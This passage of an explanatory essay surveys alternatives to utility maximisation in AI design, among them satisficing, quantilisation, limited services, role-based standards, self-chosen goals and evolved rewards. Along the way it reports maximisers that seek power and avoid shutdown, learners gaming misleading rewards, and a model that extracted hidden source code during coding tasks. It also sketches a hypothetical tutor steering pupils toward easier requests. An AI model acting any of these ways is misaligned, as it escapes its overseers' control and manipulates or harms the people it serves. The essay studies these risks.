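The transport example is persuasive because both decisions spend the same budget on the same kind of benefit, but it doesn't show that one function should compare a saved life with a student's choice of university. An explicit function exposes only the trade-offs it includes, and optimising it strongly can sacrifice whatever the function leaves out. An explicit function also doesn't guarantee consistent choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a 2022 result by Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can make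 choices that satisfy the axioms in a reasonable amount of computing time.

The same paper gives two reasons to consider other designs. A system that ranks everything may push people towards one of two options, such as careers, that they haven't ranked themselves. Researchers have also shown that maximisers of a wide range of utility functions seek power over their environment and avoid being shut down.

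### Settling for good enough

In 1956, Herbert Simon proposed an alternative called satisficing, which means accepting any option above a threshold. It works best when there are several requirements. A family might want a house with three bedrooms, a commute under 40 minutes and a price below £350,000. They can take the first house that meets all three without deciding how many minutes a bedroom is worth. If no house does, they have to relax one, and then they need to know how much a bedroom is worth to them.

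But satisficing gives an agent no reason to avoid extreme options. Suppose someone asks a program to raise at least £10,000 for charity. A sponsored walk would raise £11,000, and emptying a stranger's bank account would raise £50,000. A program that maximised the money would choose the theft. A satisficing program would accept either plan, so its choice would depend on which one it found first.

A satisficing agent can still end up maximising when outcomes are uncertain. If the designer gives a utility of 1 for reaching £10,000 and 0 for falling short, and the program maximises expected utility, it will choose a theft with a 99% chance of success over a walk with a 95% chance. The designer could tell the program to accept any plan with at least a 90% chance, but would then have to choose this second threshold too. A satisficing agent might also build a maximiser to do the job, since that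 can be a very effective way to reach a threshold.

*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* looks for agents that don't use a utility function at all. It criticizes quantilisation, the best-known successor to satisficing, for still relying on one. But someone still has to decide what an agent with aspirations should aspire to. Satisficing can let a designer avoid setting exchange rates between requirements, at least as long as every requirement can be met, but the designer still has to include everything that matters in a threshold.

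### Choosing among ordinary actions

Quantilisation makes extreme plans unlikely by relying on the fact that people rarely choose them. For example, people who raise money for charity rarely steal. Jessica Taylor developed the method at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and *New paper* (MIRI, 2015) summarises her work. The designer starts with a baseline, a probability distribution over actions that might reflect how likely a person is to take each one. The program ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction q of the baseline.

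Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the baseline, and Q(a) its probability under the quantiliser. With q = 0.1, the program discards all but the best tenth of the baseline, which makes the remaining actions up to ten times as likely as before. In general,

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the harm that the action does and that the utility function leaves out, and suppose it is never negative. Then

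expected harm = Σₐ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σₐ D(a) × c(a)

The last sum is the expected harm of ordinary behaviour, so with q = 0.1 the quantiliser's expected harm is at most ten times as large. For example, suppose one fundraising plan in 10,000 is a theft that does £1 million of harm, and the others do none. Ordinary behaviour then does £100 of harm on average. If the theft is in the top tenth, the quantiliser chooses it one time in 1,000 and does £1,000 of harm on average, whereas a maximiser that ranks the theft first chooses it every time.

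The best argument for the method is that the designer doesn't need to know which plan is harmful or why. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better.

The bound is less useful for tasks at which people rarely succeed. If one ordinary attempt in a million would find a cure for a disease, nearly all of the best tenth of attempts are failures. To make success likely, q would have to be close to one in a million, and the bound would then allow about a million times the ordinary harm. *Embedded Agency* cautions that this makes it tempting to keep lowering q, because performance seems to improve until the system fails, possibly without warning.

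Repeated choices also weaken the bound. Suppose a disaster takes three steps, and a person has a 1% chance of taking each one. The chance that the person takes all three is one in a million. A quantiliser that chooses each step separately with q = 0.1 may have a 10% chance of taking each one, which raises the risk to one in a thousand. The designer can avoid this by quantilising over whole plans, but then has to know how likely people are to follow each plan.

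The derivation also assumed that the function leaves out only harm. Suppose the top tenth of plans each do £900 of omitted harm, and the rest each do £100 of omitted good. The average omitted harm is then zero, so the bound of ten times the average is also zero, but the quantiliser picks from the top tenth and does £900 of harm every time. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) derives a weaker guarantee for cases where the omitted good has a known upper limit. If neither the good nor the harm has a limit, only imitating the baseline has any guarantee.

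Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward but was rewarded for leaning forward. In another, a car had to get over a hill but was rewarded for being far to the right. The third was a pinball game in which a player can keep scoring by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. Standard learners exploited all three rewards. The quantilisers, which imitated the highest-scoring human attempts, did better than the standard learners on the true objective in every task.

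Quantilisers did less well against plain imitation of all the attempts. The strictest quantiliser, with q = 0.01, was clearly better at hopping, but on the other two tasks quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. Of the three tasks, the theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. The guarantee is for an exact quantiliser, whereas Carey's programs had to learn an approximation from a limited number of attempts (380 for pinball).

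Developers can get much the same bound with a language model by having it write ten answers and keeping the one with the highest score. No answer becomes more than ten times as likely as it was with a single attempt. Training a system to quantilise by itself is harder, and is an open problem according to a comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

A quantiliser still needs a utility function to rank actions, though it can tolerate a worse one. The designer specifies the rest through the fraction and the baseline. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) has the designer supply the threshold for its quantilising agent, and leaves open whether the agent could set its own. The baseline matters even more, because theft would no longer be rare if the baseline treated every possible action as equally likely. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers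 Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilisers with this uniform baseline in its analysis.

Human behaviour is a more sensible baseline, but it can change. MIRI suggests that a quantiliser won't hand its task to a maximiser if doing so would be bizarre under the baseline. It was reasonable to assume in 2015 that it would be, but people now hand tasks to AI systems every day.

### Giving each system a limited task

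A designer can also keep the utility function and restrict what the system does. In 2019 Eric Drexler described a future in which AI consists of many services with limited tasks, such as translating documents or planning delivery routes, instead of one agent with goals of its own. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* explains why such tools could be safer. They do a limited amount of computation, then stop when they find an answer or run out of time. Since they have no representation of themselves in the world, they can't prefer to keep running.

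A utility function is also easier to write for a narrow task. People can usually trade quality against cost easily when buying groceries, or time against comfort when planning a trip, but they may be unable to say how much the groceries or the trip are worth compared with a friendship. If each system has its own function, nobody has to make that comparison. A mistake in the grocery function can still produce a bad shopping list, but it is unlikely to affect much else.

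Services can affect each other, however. Suppose one program heats a house as cheaply as possible and another opens the windows whenever the air is stale. Each does its job well, but together they waste a lot of fuel. Someone has to decide how much fresh air is worth on a cold day, either by changing one of the programs or by adding a third to coordinate them. With more services, the coordinator's utility function starts to look like the general utility function the designer was trying to avoid.

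Giving a capable system a limited task doesn't always limit what it does. During METR's coding tasks, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code. Designers therefore have to restrict what the system can access as well as what it is asked to achieve.

Companies want assistants that can do many tasks. They could give an assistant a different reward function for each request, but if it maximises its total reward, it has a reason to influence what people request. Suppose a tutoring program earns 0.9 for a spelling lesson and 0.5 for an algebra lesson, because spelling is easier to teach. Over ten lessons, it earns 7 from a pupil who divides them equally between the two subjects and 9 from one who takes only spelling, so it could increase its reward by persuading pupils to skip algebra.

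*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes removing this incentive with incomplete preferences, adapting an idea that Elliott Thornley developed for agents that neither seek nor avoid being switched off. The tutor would rank two histories only if the pupil made the same requests in both. It would prefer a good algebra lesson to a bad one, but it couldn't compare five algebra lessons with five spelling lessons, so it would have no reason to promote either. However, it would also have no reason to avoid influencing the pupil by accident, and according to the paper, nobody yet knows how to build such preferences into systems at scale.

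Limited AI services reduce how much a designer has to specify, because no single utility function has to cover everything. But someone must then decide where each task ends, what each system may access or change, and what happens when two tasks conflict.

### Standards for each role

People who work for others rarely try to maximise their clients' preferences. An accountant follows professional standards, some of which protect people other than the client. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends that each AI system likewise follow standards suited to its role, which everyone with a stake in that role would help negotiate.

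For a general assistant, the paper suggests asking what makes a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what someone wants, or that their wishes in one situation carry over to another. It recognises that some choices are hard. If the graduate with job offers in Leeds and Oslo asked for advice, it would help her understand the two jobs without pretending to know which was better. It lets people's values develop without manipulating them, and it may refuse to harm others.

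The strongest argument for this approach is that people's preferences change. An assistant that maximises the satisfaction of its owner's current preferences might stop her from acquiring new ones. If it maximises the satisfaction of her future preferences, it might steer her toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. More information about her preferences wouldn't solve this, because it wouldn't settle which changes the assistant should help bring about. A standard for assistants can address that directly, for example by ruling out manipulation.

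The paper adds that developers already use role-based standards without describing them that way. The raters who compare a language model's answers usually judge which is more helpful, truthful or harmless, not which they would enjoy more, so their choices are evidence about a standard.

Whether an AI should maximise a single quantity or follow a negotiated standard affects whose judgements should count. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories. If the aim is to maximise enjoyment, the majority's preference should decide, but a negotiated standard might give copyright holders a veto. Developers could also give more weight to the judgements of people most harmed by a certain kind of abuse, who are likely to know more about its effects.

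Negotiation is also difficult. If 50 groups each had a veto and each independently accepted 95% of proposals, only about 8% of proposals would pass. With fewer vetoes, someone has to decide which groups get one. The standards themselves can conflict. If someone asks for help writing an angry letter of resignation, respecting their choice and protecting their longer-term interests may require different answers. The paper leaves it to society to decide on a definitive list of standards for assistants.

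Role-based norms are probably the most realistic of these proposals for a general assistant, since people already use such norms to settle disputes about doctors, teachers and lawyers. But people still have to specify what they want by negotiating the norms, and developers then have to turn the result into training scores, which they could get wrong. Similarly, under the ranked driving rules, developers still had to specify a tolerance in place of a weight.

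### Agents that choose their own objectives

People also set themselves goals that nobody gave them, and some researchers want AI systems to do the same. Abel and colleagues want more research on agents that never finish learning, and they treat this learning as adaptation. They quote a standard textbook's remark that an agent can always try to increase its reward without ever reaching a maximum. They recommend considering other ways to describe goals, including constraints, logical statements and open-ended goals, though they don't reject rewards.

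*Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) proposes a rule by which an agent could choose its goals. Each goal is a state to reach, with a reward of 1 for being there and 0 otherwise. The agent chooses the goal from which it expects the most pleasant surprise. If it chose the goal with the highest expected reward, it would keep choosing the easiest one nearby.

The surprise at each step, known as the prediction error, is

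δₜ = rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

where rₜ is the reward, γ the discount and V̂(s) the agent's estimate of the future reward from state s. When we add up the discounted surprises, every estimate after the first cancels, which leaves

expected total surprise = V(s₀) − V̂(s₀)

where V(s₀) is the reward that the agent would really get from its starting state.

Suppose an agent scores each task by the difference between the result it expects and the result it would get, and picks the task with the highest score. It can choose between a maze it has mastered, a door it can't open and a climb it has barely tried. It correctly expects 0.9 from the maze and 0 from the door, so neither would surprise it and both score zero. It expects 0.2 from the climb but would get 0.6, so the climb scores 0.4 and the agent chooses it. Once it has learned to expect 0.6, the climb also scores zero and the agent moves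 on to something else.

Gershman wants such a rule to lead the agent to many different goals, to favour those it can achieve, and to be hard to cheat. An agent that cheated by making everything rewarding would soon expect rewards everywhere and get no more surprises. But an agent that fully expected a pleasant surprise wouldn't be surprised, so it's unclear how it could anticipate one. Gershman therefore assumes that the estimates stay fixed, or change only slowly, while the agent chooses.

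The paper's evidence comes from psychology, not from experiments with artificial agents, and Gershman acknowledges that the framework isn't yet a practical algorithm. In one study, researchers asked four- and five-year-olds to fetch a pencil from a wall, and most took one within easy reach. When asked to play a game to get the pencil, they tended to choose a pencil they had to jump for. This fits the idea that people choose goals that test their abilities, but it doesn't favor Gershman's formula over other versions of that idea.

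An interesting goal also doesn't have to be a good one. Gershman mentions a man who visited 46,495 pubs to set a world record, and people who skilfully tamper with medical records to get drugs. An agent's progress could exceed its expectations as much in picking locks as in cooking.

### Evolving reward functions

In *Habitats*, Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026) built a system in which a language model writes reward functions as short programs. The system trains a separate policy on each reward function, then scores every policy with every function. It keeps a reward function only if the policy trained on that function scores higher on it than random behaviour and all the other policies.

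For example, suppose a simulated cheetah has three policies, scored by their speed in metres per second:

| Policy trained for | Forward speed | Backward speed | Speed in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | 10 | −10 | 10 |
| Backward speed | −8 | 8 | 8 |
| Speed in either direction | 7 | −7 | 7 |

The forward and backward rewards survive because the policy trained for each one gets the highest score in its column. The third reward dies out because the forward policy scores higher on it than the policy trained for it.

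A language model acting as planner then uses the scores to decide which survivors to modify or combine. It is instructed to try something radically different if the policies have become too similar. Another language model writes the new reward programs. In the real experiments, this produced a cheetah that galloped backwards and others that crawled or jumped on the spot.

Bolouri and colleagues compared the full system with two simpler versions, using three simulated bodies and a card game with no rules for winning. They also chose ten card tasks before the evolution began. For each task, a new program learned to switch between 15 of the evolved policies and competed with a program that had trained on that task alone for 20,000 games.

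| Method | Final skill at own reward (0 to 1) | Final diversity of behaviour (0 to 1) | Card tasks won after 10,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rewards each time | 0.75 | 0.16 | 47% |
| Modified survivors, no planner | 0.82 | 0.22 | 53% |
| Habitats | 0.85 | 0.38 | 62% |

The evolved policies were therefore useful for tasks that were not used to create them, with half as many new games. That count excludes the games needed to evolve the policies, which are worthwhile only if people reuse the policies for many tasks. The advantage over the version without a planner is also small, at two or three extra wins out of thirty (ten tasks with three runs each). The diversity scores are harder to compare, because each method's policies were measured with that method's own rewards.

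The researchers, not the agents, decided which rewards would survive, and they asked the language models for simple rewards that lead to "interesting and diverse behaviors". The survival rule tests whether a policy can learn a reward, not whether the result is worth having, so a reward for knocking people over could pass. To find out whether the policies were useful, the researchers had to test them on ten tasks whose objectives they had written themselves.

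Bolouri and colleagues recognise that a system like theirs could produce unintended goals outside a simulator. They would require restricted permissions, independent evaluation, a reliable way to stop the system and human approval before deploying it in the real world. Whoever gave that approval would need a standard for deciding which evolved objectives were acceptable, and Habitats doesn't provide one.
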